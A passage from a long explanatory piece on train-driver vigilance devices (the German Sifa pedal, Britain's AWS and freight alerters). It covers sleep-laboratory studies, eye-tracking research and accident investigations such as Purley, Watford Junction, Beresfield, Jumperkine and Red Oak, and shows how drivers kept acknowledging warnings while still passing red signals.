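A driver can miss a signal by dozing between two pedal releases. Suppose a driver can see a yellow signal from 400 metres away. At 160 km/h, the train covers that distance in 9 seconds. A driver who releases the pedal every 15 seconds could release it before the signal came into view, doze, and release it again after the train had passed the signal. A supervisor who later checked the log would find two prompt releases.

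### What practice improved

Peter and colleagues warned that their 1983 samples did not support general conclusions, and that they had not yet examined the effects of training. They then tested twelve experienced train drivers under similarly monotonous conditions. The drivers' alertness fell sharply, yet all twelve operated the Sifa device without major errors. Adequate performance again depended on arousal timed to the device's cycle.

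For seven of these drivers, the researchers calculated how closely pedal use, brain waves and heart rate varied together. When a driver released the pedal after a phase of light sleep, the driver's heart rate jumped more than such a small movement required and peaked after the movement. The researchers concluded that the drivers' strain came from the effort of repeatedly regaining alertness, not from monotony.

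In *Occupational performance of a paced secondary task under conditions of sensory deprivation*, Peter, Cassel and colleagues (1990) compared the results of twelve train drivers with those of twelve truck drivers who had no training with the Sifa.

| | Train drivers | Truck drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached light sleep at least once | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Horn warnings in relation to episodes of light sleep | Fewer | More |
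| Horn warnings while only slightly drowsy | More | Fewer |
| Failures equivalent to an emergency braking | 0 | 3 |

The train drivers were sleepier than the truck drivers but operated the device better, though only at deeper levels of drowsiness. When both groups were only slightly drowsy, the truck drivers received fewer warnings, perhaps because the task was new and still held their interest. Once theta waves appeared, the truck drivers began to miss responses, while the train drivers mostly kept responding in time.

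Practice had therefore improved the timing of the train drivers' awakenings without making the drivers more alert or the awakenings less physically stressful, since their hearts still raced each time. An employer who judged the two groups by their pedal records would have chosen the group that slept more. Nobody in the chamber had to look for a signal, so the experiment cannot show whether practice helped or harmed the drivers' ability to watch for signals on the line.

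With so few participants, a split at least as uneven as nine against four would turn up about one time in ten even if the two groups were equally prone to doze (Fisher's exact test), and three failures are too few to give a reliable rate. The difference in warnings per episode of light sleep, however, was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The groups also differed in more than training. Train drivers work irregular shifts, so they may have arrived more tired or been better at dozing in odd places. That could explain why more of them fell asleep, but it doesn't explain well why they then received fewer warnings.

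### Drowsiness with a vehicle to drive

Unlike a driver in a cab, participants were in a dark, silent room with their eyes closed and only a pedal to press. These conditions encouraged sleep and removed anything that might have interrupted it. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep pressing the pedal while they doze, but not how often drivers do so in service.

The group's car experiments come closer, although Peter and colleagues described them only briefly. People drove at night on monotonous roads with a simulated Sifa in the car. They had their eyes open and a real task to do, but their EEG and blink lengths showed phases of reduced vigilance. The experimenter and a camera in the car both recorded markedly worse driving, yet the drivers kept operating the Sifa pedal satisfactorily, even though they had no training on it. The researchers had wanted to run similar tests on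 locomotives but met technical problems and a lack of support from the railway authorities.

Other researchers studied simulated or real train driving. In Paris, Coblentz, Cabon and Ignazi (1989), in *Human operator efficiency in monotonous transport operations. Effects on safety*, examined the relationship between pedal use and vigilance in a simulated monotonous run, recording drivers' brain waves and the effort they put into the pedal. Cabon and colleagues (1993), in *Human Vigilance in Railway and Long-Haul Flight Operation*, took recording equipment into working cabs and cockpits. They observed many lapses in vigilance among train drivers, including while the drivers were busy with their hands. Hand movements therefore did not prove that a driver was alert, even when they were not part of the rhythm of operating the Sifa. Among airline crews, they found that two people could lapse at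 the same time, as the two men at Hoxie did.

The best-known field EEG recordings of train drivers come from Sweden. Åkerstedt (2024), in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, recalls that people advised him and Lars Torsvall against the attempt because the locomotive's electromagnetic field would swamp the signal. It did, but they recovered the signal by filtering. They reported in 1987 that alpha and theta activity rose considerably when drivers worked at night. On several occasions a driver fell asleep at the controls, and one such driver passed a red signal without stopping. These episodes coincided with especially strong alpha activity, slow eye movements as the lids closed, and the drivers' reports of sleepiness.

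Alpha activity rose steeply after about an hour of driving in the one driver whose recording Åkerstedt reproduces. He also found that train drivers slept about three hours less during the day after a night shift than they did at night. At a paper mill where workers watched the process on screens, a fifth of the night-shift workers he recorded fell asleep at work.

Alpha waves mean opposite things in the Marburg chamber and the Swedish cabs. Strong alpha is a sign of being awake when the eyes are closed, but an alert person with open eyes produces little of it, so a rise then suggests that the person is losing the struggle to stay awake. Lees and colleagues (2023), in *Psychophysiology of Monotonous Driving, Fatigue and Sleepiness in Train and Non-Professional Drivers*, found a pattern that points the other way. They recorded 63 passenger train drivers and 30 other people during a monotonous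 driving task, and those who scored higher for fatigue and sleepiness had *less* theta, alpha and beta activity. The Swedish team followed the same drivers through a night, whereas Lees and colleagues compared different people, partly on questionnaires about their usual sleep, so both findings can be right. But together they make it risky to treat one frequency band as a direct measure of sleepiness. Åkerstedt now thinks that a person's own rating is the best indicator of dangerous sleepiness.

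The Marburg conclusion doesn't depend on exactly how alpha activity is interpreted, because spindles and slow waves are firmer evidence of sleep and the car drivers' performance also fell.

Researchers have since used simulators to observe professional drivers missing signals. In *Monotony, Fatigue and Microsleeps*, Stein and Naumann (2016) had eleven train drivers operate a realistic replica of a cab. The drivers reacted more slowly in the monotonous condition than in the normal one, and rated themselves as considerably sleepier as the run went on. Five had microsleeps, and six passed a red signal. The microsleeps may not have caused the missed signals, because at least one of the six drivers had no recorded microsleep, and the two groups may not have overlapped at all.

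### Whether the pedal keeps the driver awake

A defender of the Sifa can accept all of these results and still argue that the device counteracts drowsiness, whatever its faults as a test. The subjects in the chamber woke up every time they had to release the pedal, and without it they might have fallen into deep sleep and stayed there. On this view, a driver who wakes four times a minute is much safer than one who doesn't wake at all. The NTSB had made a similar argument after the collision at Anding.

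This must be partly right, because the horn woke people from light sleep and their brain activity rose around each release. Peter and colleagues described the mechanism in almost these terms, as interrupting phases of low vigilance without preventing them.

How much the interruptions help is less certain. Everyone in the chamber had a pedal, so the Marburg experiments cannot show how people would have fared without one. The arousals were short, and the practised drivers, who were best at producing them, also dozed more. Perhaps they could doze more because they reliably woke in time to avoid the alarm. If the car drivers had such arousals, these did not stop their driving from getting worse.

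A proper test would compare the same people with and without the device and measure something other than their resets. *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* (Rohter and Jacobius, 1990) describes an American experiment that did both. Sixteen locomotive engineers each made four runs of about an hour and a half in a full-size simulator, two with a new alerter and two without. The researchers judged alertness by how well the engineers handled the train, including their use of throttle and brakes, the forces between the cars, and their signals at road crossings.

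Rohter and Jacobius had planned to compare rested engineers with engineers who had just come off duty. The engineers' interpretation of the law on working hours ruled that out, so the researchers redefined "unrested" as having spent at least four hours on the job or in a simulator. They also staged a danger of a head-on collision during the runs, but it surprised nobody because every engineer was already entering the yard at a suitable speed. The researchers offered their measurements for use in later judgements of the device. The experiment probably included few sleepy engineers, who mattered most for the defender's argument.

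In a more recent laboratory study, Buckley and colleagues (2016, *Consciousness and Cognition*) compared people doing a tracking task alone with people doing it alongside another task. Microsleeps became more frequent over time with tracking alone but not with both tasks, which suggests that a second task can hold off sleep. However, the heavier load made lapses of attention more likely. If this carries over to the cab, a demanding vigilance prompt may keep the driver awake but take attention from the line. A prompt that needs only an automatic movement leaves attention free, but it may do little to keep the driver awake because the movement is hardly a second task.

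Timing also limits the benefit. Lapses of responsiveness typically last between half a second and 15 seconds, according to Buckley and colleagues. Most would fit between two Sifa releases 15 seconds apart, and all would fit within the 30 seconds the device allows.

### What a missed reset is worth

A reset and a missed reset are not equally informative, which a simple calculation can show. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a driver is drowsy after a timely reset:

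P(drowsy | reset) = P(reset | drowsy) × P(drowsy) / P(reset)

Suppose a driver on a night run is drowsy 20% of the time and resets the device in time on 99.9% of cycles when alert and 99% when drowsy. These figures are invented to match the finding that people rarely fail in either state. The probability that the driver is drowsy falls from 20% to 19.9% after a timely reset and rises to 71% after a missed one.

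A miss is therefore a good reason to act, but a supervisor learns almost nothing from a timely reset. If practice raises the drowsy driver's success rate from 99% to 99.8%, a miss implies only a 33% chance of drowsiness, because most misses then come from alert drivers who are busy with something else. The train drivers' greater skill compared with the truck drivers therefore makes the alarm weaker evidence of drowsiness too. This may be why forced brakings on the German railway clustered in shunting.

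Tired drivers may miss more prompts. In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025) had 14 professional drivers sit through three automated runs in a simulator, with nothing to do except operate the dead-man's handle and sound the horn at objects on the track. A 55-minute memory task during the second run tired them. They missed more of the handle's reminders in the third run than in the first. The effect was large, but with so few drivers it was not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

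*Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) might seem to count against the Marburg results. Nine experienced American engineers each spent four to six hours in a simulator, and the researchers analysed more than 43 hours of video. They found no evidence of habituation, in which a person responds less to a sound after hearing it many times, although fatigue may have affected some of the engineers towards the end.

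The German drivers described nearly the reverse of habituation. People who have habituated to an alarm answer it more slowly or ignore it, whereas people who answer automatically still respond promptly, and may even get faster, because they no longer think about what the sound means before responding. Measuring whether and how fast engineers respond therefore cannot distinguish automatic responses from attentive ones. The nine engineers had also been hearing alerters for years, so any change in their responses may have happened long before they entered the simulator.

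Ozdemir and colleagues recommended further observation on working locomotives. To detect automatic responding, researchers would also need to ask engineers who had just reset the vigilance device what the last signal had shown.

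## Acknowledging a warning without acting on it: the British Automatic Warning System

Unlike the timer behind a Sifa pedal, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) is connected to the signals. It makes one sound before a clear signal and another before a restrictive signal, and the driver has to respond only to the second. A driver who hears the second sound has some information about the line ahead, but may acknowledge the warning without acting on it.

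### From the magnet to the disc

A pair of magnets lies between the rails about 183 metres (200 yards) before each signal, and a receiver under the train detects them. The first is a permanent magnet, which always prepares the equipment to give a warning. The second is an electromagnet, powered only when the signal is green. If the receiver detects both, a bell or chime sounds in the cab, a disc on the driver's desk shows plain black, and the driver doesn't have to do anything. If it detects only the first, a horn sounds. A power failure at the electromagnet therefore causes an unnecessary warning, which is safer than a false bell.

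The driver silences the horn by pressing a button. The disc then shows yellow and black segments, which is why drivers call it the sunflower, and stays that way as a reminder until the train reaches the next magnets. If the driver doesn't press the button within a few seconds, the system applies the brakes.

When a train approaches a yellow signal at 100 mph, the AWS horn sounds about four seconds before the train passes the signal. Once the driver has pressed the button, AWS does nothing to slow the train, which can continue at 100 mph, or accelerate, towards the red signal a mile beyond.

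A timed vigilance device prompts the driver after a certain time, whereas AWS prompts the driver when the train reaches a certain place. AWS demands no response on a long run of green signals, so it cannot detect that a driver has collapsed there, and a train needs a vigilance device as well. Close to a restrictive signal, AWS prompts the driver at the right place, but a driver who is wide awake can hear the horn, press the button and be wrong about what the horn refers to. This is a different failure from the one at Marburg, where practised subjects responded in time while dozing.

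### One horn for several conditions

British railways developed AWS for semaphore signals, which have a moving arm. The semaphore that gives drivers advance notice of a stop signal shows either clear or caution, so two sounds were enough. Many main lines now have colour-light signals with four indications: green, double yellow, single yellow and red. Double yellow means that the next signal is at single yellow and the one after that is probably red. AWS sounds the same horn for every indication except green.

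Railways later put magnets before some speed restrictions and level crossings too. For a permanent speed restriction, they generally did so where trains had to slow by about 30% or more.

| What the train is approaching | Sound | Disc after the driver responds | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green signal | Bell | Black | Continue |
| Double yellow signal | Horn | Yellow and black | Prepare to find the next signal at yellow |
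| Single yellow signal | Horn | Yellow and black | Prepare to stop at the next signal |
| Red signal | Horn | Yellow and black | Stop at this signal |
| Speed restriction with a magnet | Horn | Yellow and black | Slow to the new limit before it begins |

A driver following another train through closely spaced signals may meet one yellow after another and has to cancel a horn at each. McLeod and colleagues quote the railway writer G. F. Allen, who warned in 1965 of a real risk that frequent cancelling would degenerate into a reflex. They also quote another writer, Adrian Vaughan, who said the people who adopted the system had assumed that a driver would always take notice of the signal.

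### Purley, 1989

On 4 March 1989 a train from Littlehampton to London Victoria ran into the back of another that was crossing onto the same track just north of Purley station. Five passengers died and 88 people needed hospital treatment. The Department of Transport's *Report on the Collision that occurred on 4th March 1989 at Purley* (1990) includes the evidence of the Littlehampton train's driver, who had never passed a signal at danger without authority in 22 years of driving. He remembered a green signal some way before Purley but not the next two, which would normally show double yellow and single yellow when the Purley signal was red. Near the end of the platform, at 60 to 70 mph, he saw the red signal and fully applied the emergency brake. He told the inquiry that "it ran through my mind it should not be that colour".

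Later writers, including Vaughan, state that the driver must have cancelled two AWS warnings. He believed that he had not. If he was right and the equipment was working, it would have applied the brakes three seconds after the first horn. The guard had returned to his van a few miles before Purley and said he would have noticed any earlier braking. A railway traffic controller travelling as a passenger knew that trains braked before a junction south of Purley when the signal there was against them, but he could not recall the train doing so that day. The driver therefore very probably cancelled both warnings and did not remember doing so, although the crash, in which his coach fell down an embankment, may have damaged his memory.

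He also had recent reasons to expect that caution signals would clear. Leaving Hove on the same trip, he had passed a double yellow and a single yellow, and the next signal had turned green before he reached it. Just before Gatwick another double yellow had done the same. About half an hour before the accident, a different driver approaching Purley had met a double yellow, a single yellow and a red, and the red cleared as that driver crawled along the platform. The Littlehampton driver's remark about the colour fits such an expectation, but since he remembered neither caution signal, nobody can tell whether he misjudged them or never took them in.

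### Watford Junction, 1996

On 8 August 1996, a passenger train from London Euston passed a red signal south of Watford Junction and stopped in the path of an empty train, which hit it at about 50 mph. One passenger died and 69 people were injured. The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) railway inspectorate investigated, and had signalling records and data from a recorder at the back of the train. HSE's *Railway Accident at Watford* (1998) describes how the driver slowed for a 60 mph limit through Bushey station and then accelerated. He passed a single yellow signal at 65 mph under full power. He was travelling at about 68 mph when the red signal came into view and he braked fully.

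The train passed the red signal at 45 mph and stopped 203 metres beyond it. At the recorded braking rate, it needed about 490 metres to stop from 68 mph, so the driver had begun to brake less than 300 metres before the signal. The brakes worked normally. HSE also criticised the layout, because a misplaced speed restriction and the lack of a normal overlap had reduced the safety margin beyond the signal. If the speed restriction had been in the right place or the overlap had been normal, the train would still have passed the red signal but probably would not have collided with anything.

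A recorder in the leading cab should have shown whether the driver received a horn and cancelled it, but it had stopped working ten hours before the accident. The evidence that he cancelled the warnings is therefore indirect, as at Purley, but it is strong for the second warning. The train was still running under power 435 metres beyond the yellow signal, about 20 seconds after it crossed the magnets. If he had not cancelled the horn, the system would have applied the brakes within seven seconds. A court later acquitted the driver of manslaughter.

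Neither investigation had a record of how the driver used the AWS button. Together, their findings make it very likely that experienced drivers acknowledged warnings and then failed to brake, but they cannot show what either man was thinking when he pressed the button.

### Southall, and when drivers look at signals

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed two caution signals and then a red one at Southall, and hit a freight train that was crossing its path. Seven people died. The high-speed train's AWS was faulty and railway staff had switched it off, so no horn sounded at any of the three signals and the driver had no warnings to cancel.

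An eye-movement study contradicted witnesses who told the public inquiry that drivers always looked at a signal before the warning sounded. If the witnesses were right, losing the horn should have made little difference. The study, *Allocation of attention among train drivers* (Merat, Mills and colleagues, 2002), recorded the eye positions of only ten experienced drivers, on a passenger train in normal service. Fixations, in which the eyes rest on one point, took up about 63% of the last 15 to 20 seconds before a signal. How the drivers divided their attention depended heavily on the signal they were approaching and the one they had just passed.

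*An investigation of train driver visual strategies* (Luke, Brook-Carter and colleagues, 2005) gives more detail from a pilot study of ten drivers. One of Merat's co-authors led the pilot, and it probably used the same recordings. Drivers first looked at a signal about eight seconds before reaching it, and they looked earlier and for longer at caution signals. Many first looks came after the AWS alarm sounded.

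Speed may explain part of the disagreement with the witnesses. At 50 mph a train takes about eight seconds to cover the 183 metres from the magnets to the signal, so the alarm would sound at about the time of the average first look. If drivers first look eight seconds before reaching the signal at every speed, the alarm would sound about four seconds after that look at 100 mph and more than five seconds before it at 30 mph. The witnesses would then have been closer to the truth about fast trains than about slow ones.

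Luke and colleagues then fitted eye trackers to 86 drivers on ten routes and coded the last 15 seconds of 506 approaches frame by frame. In the approaches to post-mounted signals where the tracker recorded a glance at the signal, the first recorded glance came on average only 4.6 seconds before the train passed it. The published counts imply that the tracker recorded no glance at the signal in 168 of the 330 approaches to post-mounted signals.

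The drivers may have missed fewer than half of those signals. The researchers ignored looks shorter than 0.17 seconds and lost about 16% of the data. A driver could also have identified a signal more than 15 seconds away, or seen its colour out of the corner of an eye. But a manager responsible for driving standards was in the cab throughout, which probably encouraged the drivers to be careful. The recordings therefore cast doubt on the witnesses' claim that drivers always look first.

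They also suggest that AWS helps when its sound draws drivers' eyes to a signal, as in the study by Merat and colleagues. The driver at Southall had no working horn. One might have prevented his crash, but the drivers at Purley and Watford Junction probably each got two warnings and still didn't brake in time.

### What drivers reported about cancelling

RSSB was considering using AWS for more purposes, such as giving extra notice of signals that trains had repeatedly passed at danger, and commissioned a study of the risks. In *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 drivers, rode in cabs, held group discussions and examined incident records and a sample of data from a train's recorder.

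Of the 277 drivers, 155 (56%) said they had cancelled an AWS warning "automatically" at least once. About three quarters of those said they had done so one to six times, and very few said it happened every day. Their explanations included personal factors, the number of warnings, and long periods of running under caution signals. About a fifth of the reasons concerned the use of AWS for things other than signals. One driver said a horn for a temporary speed restriction could seem less important than the restrictive signals ahead.

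The 56% is hard to interpret as a measure of danger. The true figure could be much higher, because a driver who cancels a warning without thinking may not remember it, as perhaps happened at Purley. But some of the drivers may have already seen the signal and begun planning their braking when they cancelled the warning, in which case cancelling it without thinking was harmless.

More than three quarters of the drivers also reported encountering a magnet they weren't expecting, and 16% had been confused about what a warning meant. The drivers ranked emergency, temporary and permanent speed restrictions as the three factors most likely to increase risk with AWS.

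Yet the drivers regarded AWS very positively as an aid to safe driving, and thought the network would be less safe if railways used it only for signals. They said defensive driving largely overcame its limitations. These opinions are compatible with their complaints, because a horn before a speed restriction can prevent a driver from taking a curve too fast while also making the next horn at a signal slightly less informative. McLeod and colleagues concluded that the additional uses had increased the risk of driver error, but did not weigh this against the accidents the additional warnings may have prevented.

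### Eleven horns on a train recorder

For seven of the eleven AWS horns in the recorder data, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn began. For the other four, the driver responded in 0.60 seconds on average (range 0.49 to 0.89), which leaves little time to look up, identify a signal and decide what to do. McLeod and colleagues interpreted the speed as a sign that the response was highly learned, anticipatory, or both.

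The early presses could be a reflex on seeing the magnets, which are visible on the track ahead, or a sign of close attention, since a driver who has seen a yellow signal knows that a horn is coming. To tell these apart, one would need to know whether the driver also pressed early before bells, which don't require a response. A driver who did so at every magnet would be responding to the magnets. Pressing early only before horns would mean knowing what the signals showed or what restriction was ahead. McLeod and colleagues counted one press after a bell but did not report how many bells there were.

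The sample is also very small and covers one driver on one route on one day. Even if the eleven horns were a random sample, which they were not, seven early presses would be compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 89% (an exact 95% interval). The result shows that early pressing happens but is weak evidence of how common it is.

The driver's next action is similarly ambiguous. The driver braked immediately after three of the cancellations and accelerated during or after five. McLeod and colleagues considered the acceleration mostly appropriate, because a driver leaving a station under a yellow signal has to accelerate, and a driver already travelling below a new speed limit has no reason to slow down. The recorder at Watford Junction also showed a train accelerating past a yellow signal, and in that case it was a fatal mistake. A supervisor who saw only how the driver used the pedals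 and buttons could not distinguish the two. They would also need to know what the signals showed and how far away the next one was.

None of the eleven horns sounded after the driver had started braking. McLeod and colleagues had expected drivers to brake before the horn fairly often, since a driver who sees a yellow signal early can brake before reaching the magnets. They could not explain why this did not happen.

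### Taking the warning to mean something else

McLeod and colleagues describe the main danger as *mode error*, in which an indication has different meanings in different circumstances and a person acts on one that doesn't apply. They worked through twenty scenarios, based largely on discussions with drivers, to find where AWS could lead to such errors.

In the first scenario, the speed limit rises to 90 mph and then drops again, and the railway has installed a magnet to warn drivers of the drop. But trains accelerate so slowly that they have reached only 60 mph by then, so drivers routinely cancel the horn and carry on without braking.

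One day the signal just before that magnet is at caution, which is unusual. The driver cancels a horn for the signal and, soon afterwards, another for the speed restriction. The disc is yellow and black, as it is on every trip at this point, but it now refers both to the restriction, which requires no action, and to the signal, which requires the driver to prepare to stop. A driver who connects it only with the restriction will continue at 60 mph towards a red signal.

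This driver has heard both warnings, responded to both and perhaps thought about them. A louder horn would not help this driver, though it might help one who pressed the button without thinking. The simplest remedy in this scenario is to lower the 90 mph limit to a speed that trains can reach, because the reduction in the limit would then be too small to need a magnet.

It is much harder to tell how many real SPADs are mode errors. In the industry's incident data for 1996 to 2002, the most common cause of a SPAD was a driver's failure to respond to a caution signal. McLeod and colleagues interpreted these events as mode errors, in which the driver cancels the warning correctly but misinterprets the circumstances. But the category could also include drivers who were distracted or drowsy and did not interpret the circumstances at all.

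One official investigation found something closer to their description, though with distraction as well. After a train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett, in Wiltshire, in 2015, RAIB concluded that activity in the cab had distracted the driver, who missed the preceding caution signal. The distraction may also explain why he misunderstood an AWS warning. That misunderstanding removed a chance to recover from missing the signal.

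For each of the 20 scenarios, McLeod and colleagues noted which of eighteen factors might affect the driver while a warning was current. Expectations about the route and uncertainty about what a warning referred to each applied in 14 scenarios. A disc with more than one possible meaning and warnings that required no action each applied in 13, and monotony applied in only one. These counts describe the scenarios they chose, not how often events occur on the railway. They also assumed that more factors meant more risk, but did not weight the factors or consider how they might interact. They thought the method needed further validation and would be more immediately useful for investigating SPADs, where it could discourage explanations as simple as "driver inattention".

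Most of their remedies would reduce the number of warnings that drivers can safely ignore, or make it clearer what each warning refers to. They suggested standard layouts for temporary restrictions, reminder signs where a driver has to make a critical decision, and more space between the magnets for signals and those for speed limits. RSSB had not asked them to consider changing the equipment, for example by adding different tones, so their study doesn't show whether the ambiguous horn was worth keeping. An experimental version of AWS had already required drivers to identify the signal they were approaching.

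In 2026 AWS is still in everyday use on British main lines with lineside signals, and drivers still cancel the same horn for yellow signals, red signals and speed restrictions. The railway treats AWS as an aid to drivers, who remain responsible for obeying the signals, and has added train protection for when they fail to stop.

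## Investigations in which the driver kept responding and still passed the signal

The investigators at Purley and Watford Junction had to infer that the drivers had pressed the AWS button. In several freight accidents in Australia and the United States, a locomotive recorder logged the responses to the vigilance device, so investigators could compare them with the signals the train passed. These accidents happened on lines where no equipment would brake a train for passing a stop signal, so if the crew missed one, only the vigilance device could intervene.

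### Beresfield, 1997

On 23 October 1997, a loaded coal train of about 7,600 tonnes ran into the back of another at Beresfield, New South Wales. The striking train had a driver and an observer, who was supposed to watch for signals and help operate the vigilance device. The two had worked together for five or six years. The New South Wales Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision, Beresfield NSW* gives the recorder data for the last two minutes before the collision.

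| Time (a.m.) | Event | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6:30:15 | Train passes the caution signal | 45 km/h |
| 6:30:54 | Someone presses the vigilance button | |
| 6:31:20 | Someone presses it again | |
| 6:31:46 | Train passes the stop signal | 63 km/h |
| 6:32:02 | Driver brakes, 308 m past the stop signal | 62 km/h |
| 6:32:25 | Collision | 50 km/h |

The two men jumped about 115 metres before the impact and suffered serious injuries, as did a person on the station platform.

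The vigilance device flashed a light after 60 seconds without a response, rang a bell 17 seconds later and applied the brakes after another 17. The second press came 26 seconds after the first, before the light was due, so it was not a response to a prompt. Both men had a button, and the recorder did not log which one they used, but they said the person driving usually responded.

After the accident, Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000) reviewed the device on similar locomotives in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* and concluded that crews could operate it in a "largely automatic manner", without conscious attention. Haworth also led a 1998 Monash University study, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) quotes in a later accident report, *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024). From interviews and cab videos, the Monash researchers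 found that drivers had a very strong habit of pressing the button before the light came on, which worked because the interval never changed. They also heard of drivers pressing an imaginary button in the car on the way home.

Haworth and colleagues also state that the crew kept acknowledging the device until a collision was inevitable, but the recorded times show that the last press came roughly half a minute earlier. At that press, the train was a little over 400 metres short of the stop signal and about 1.1 km from the standing train. According to the braking table that the inquiry used, it could stop from 63 km/h in 579 metres, so the collision became unavoidable about 100 metres beyond the signal. An attentive crew could have prevented it at any point until then. The device could not have helped, because its light was not due until 6:32:20, five seconds before the impact.

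The driver had been handling the train normally, and near the caution signal he had returned a wave from the driver of a passing train. The inquiry thought he was probably awake but in a state that Canada's Transportation Safety Board calls Automatic Behaviour Syndrome, in which a fatigued person can perform familiar tasks but cannot respond quickly to critical ones. The two men were on their second night shift in a row. A computer model gave their roster a fatigue score of 83 to 84, against a recommended maximum of 80 for high-risk work. Both men said they had been sleeping well, and neither could remember what the signals had shown.

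This diagnosis is plausible but not firmly established. The score was only slightly above the limit, and it measured the roster rather than the condition of the men. Someone pressed the button while the train passed two signals, which could also happen with a crew who were wide awake and talking. The inquiry thought it almost inconceivable that the observer had noticed the danger without warning the driver, so any explanation has to account for both men missing it. Either a bad roster that they shared or a conversation between them could do so.

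The inquiry recommended a review of rosters, permanent crew pairings and radio use. It also recommended a vigilance device that required varied responses.

### Jumperkine, 2019

In the early hours of 24 December 2019, a Pacific National freight train was heading for Perth with only the driver aboard. After leaving Tammin at 11:41 p.m., it had passed 33 consecutive green signals over about 158 km and more than two hours. A grain train had stopped ahead of it at Jumperkine to let another train pass.

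The freight train passed the caution signal at 1:56:10 a.m., at about 75 km/h. It passed the stop signal 4.2 km later, at 1:59:24, at about 72 km/h. Nine seconds later, just after the locomotive had run noisily over a set of points, the driver braked lightly. The headlights then lit up the back of the grain train, and at 2:00:00 the driver applied the emergency brake with 175 metres to go. The trains collided at about 41 km/h. Grain filled the cab and the driver died.

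The vigilance device showed a light after 40 seconds without a response, added a sound after another 10, and applied the brakes 10 seconds after that. ATSB found that the driver's responses had slowed. Early in the journey, the driver usually responded to the light before the sound began. In the 35 minutes before the stop signal, most responses came only after the sound began, 50 to 60 seconds after the previous reset. There was no sign that the driver often pressed the button early, as the drivers in the Monash study did, so the device can fail without that habit.

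For about the last six minutes before the stop signal, the driver did nothing that the recorder logged except press the button. The driver closed the throttle at 1:52:54 and last pressed the button at 1:59:05. Since the device would have braked the train after a minute without a response, the driver must have pressed the button at least seven times in that period, including at least three between the caution and stop signals.

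The device would have been too slow even if the driver had lost consciousness immediately after the last press. It would have applied the brakes at 2:00:05, five seconds later than the driver did. At 72 km/h, the train covered 1.2 km in a minute, about the distance to the grain train.

The ATSB used phone records and the roster to estimate that the driver had slept for 5 to 6 hours in the previous 24, and 10.5 to 11.5 hours in the previous 48. The driver had taken a day's sick leave on 21 December, which the driver's partner attributed to tiredness. The investigators concluded that fatigue almost certainly contributed, and found too little evidence for distraction, poor visibility or a medical event. The long run of green signals may have led the driver to expect another green, especially as the signal the driver passed was rarely red, but the investigators could not determine how much this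 mattered.

Expecting a green signal is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a temporary speed limit also required trains to slow to 30 km/h about 100 metres beyond the stop signal. The limit had been in force for eight months, a sign 2.5 km before it gave notice, and the driver knew the route. Even a driver who was sure the signal would be green should have been braking for the limit, but this driver was not. About 20 minutes earlier, the same driver had slowed in good time for a 20 km/h limit at Moondyne.

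The driver's responses had begun to slow before Moondyne, so for a while the driver was responding late but still driving competently. At 1:47 the driver spoke by radio to someone on another train. The slow responses were an early sign of trouble in this case, but a supervisor who saw them at 1:40 could not have known that the driver would miss a signal at 1:56.

Four months earlier, on 14 August 2019, a Pacific National driver, also alone and with the same type of vigilance device, passed a caution signal at 95 km/h and a stop signal at 104 km/h at Beckwith, Western Australia. A controller called by radio 31 seconds later, and the train stopped about 1.6 km past the signal and 900 metres from a standing ore train. The driver told the company that they "must have dozed off". The company's investigators found that the driver had responded to the device at least eight times after the sound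 began, sometimes with the button and sometimes by moving the throttle. They recommended changes to the device, but the company had not put them into service by the time of the Jumperkine collision.

After Jumperkine, Pacific National put a second person in the cab between midnight and 6 a.m. on its one-driver trains between Kalgoorlie and Perth. A second person may help but is no guarantee, as Beresfield had shown. In March 2019 a grain train with two people in the cab had passed three stop signals at Wagga Wagga, New South Wales, while the driver kept responding to the vigilance device. Neither crew member could remember that part of the journey.

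Arc Infrastructure, which runs the network, now requires the controller to tell the driver of the next train when a train has stopped in that area, and to obtain an acknowledgement. This tests more than whether the driver is responsive. On the night of the collision, the controller had told the grain train's crew over an open radio channel that they would have to stop. The driver of the train behind could have overheard this, but nobody was required to check whether that driver had.

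### Red Oak, 2011

At 6:55 a.m. on 17 April 2011, a BNSF coal train ran into the back of a standing maintenance train near Red Oak, Iowa, at 23 mph, killing the coal train's engineer and conductor. NTSB's *Collision of BNSF Coal Train* (2012) records that the coal train had passed a caution signal and then a red one. This was not strictly a SPAD, because trains were allowed to pass that red signal without stopping. It stood on a hill, where a heavy train might be unable to start again. Beyond it, the crew had to run slowly enough to stop within half the distance they could see, and never above 20 mph.

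The train passed the red signal at about 12 mph and at first kept to 11 or 12 mph up the hill while the engineer adjusted the throttle. The crew may have been obeying the signal, or the load and the slope may have kept the train slow. It gained speed after the crest. The engineer last moved the throttle 1 minute 53 seconds before the impact, and the train ran another kilometre without any recorded action by the crew. The maintenance train was in view for the last 43 seconds, but neither crew member braked.

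At that speed the alerter gave an alarm after about two minutes without a control movement, so the next alarm was due about seven seconds after the impact. The device used a longer interval at low speed, although the crew were running on a track where another train could be just ahead.

In the previous 15 minutes, the engineer had reset the alerter three times, each time only after the light had flashed for 5 seconds and the horn had sounded for another 2 or 3. The NTSB thought he had most likely been asleep, and that the horn had roused him long enough to press the button but not to go on controlling the train. Three resets are too few to show how he usually responded. The evidence from Jumperkine is better because investigators could compare the driver's late responses with quicker ones earlier on the same trip.

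The crew's long inaction with a train in plain view is stronger evidence that they were asleep. The Board concluded that both were asleep because nearly two minutes was too long for a microsleep and it found no task that might have distracted them. Both worked irregular hours and had risk factors for sleep apnoea, though neither had ever had a sleep study.

The Board recommended that railroads screen staff in safety-sensitive jobs for sleep disorders, and that BNSF require those staff to take its fatigue course, which only about 1% of the company's employees had taken voluntarily. Because an alerter detects only inactivity, the Board also asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study ways of identifying fatigue in crews on duty and then require their use.

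### Anding, 2005

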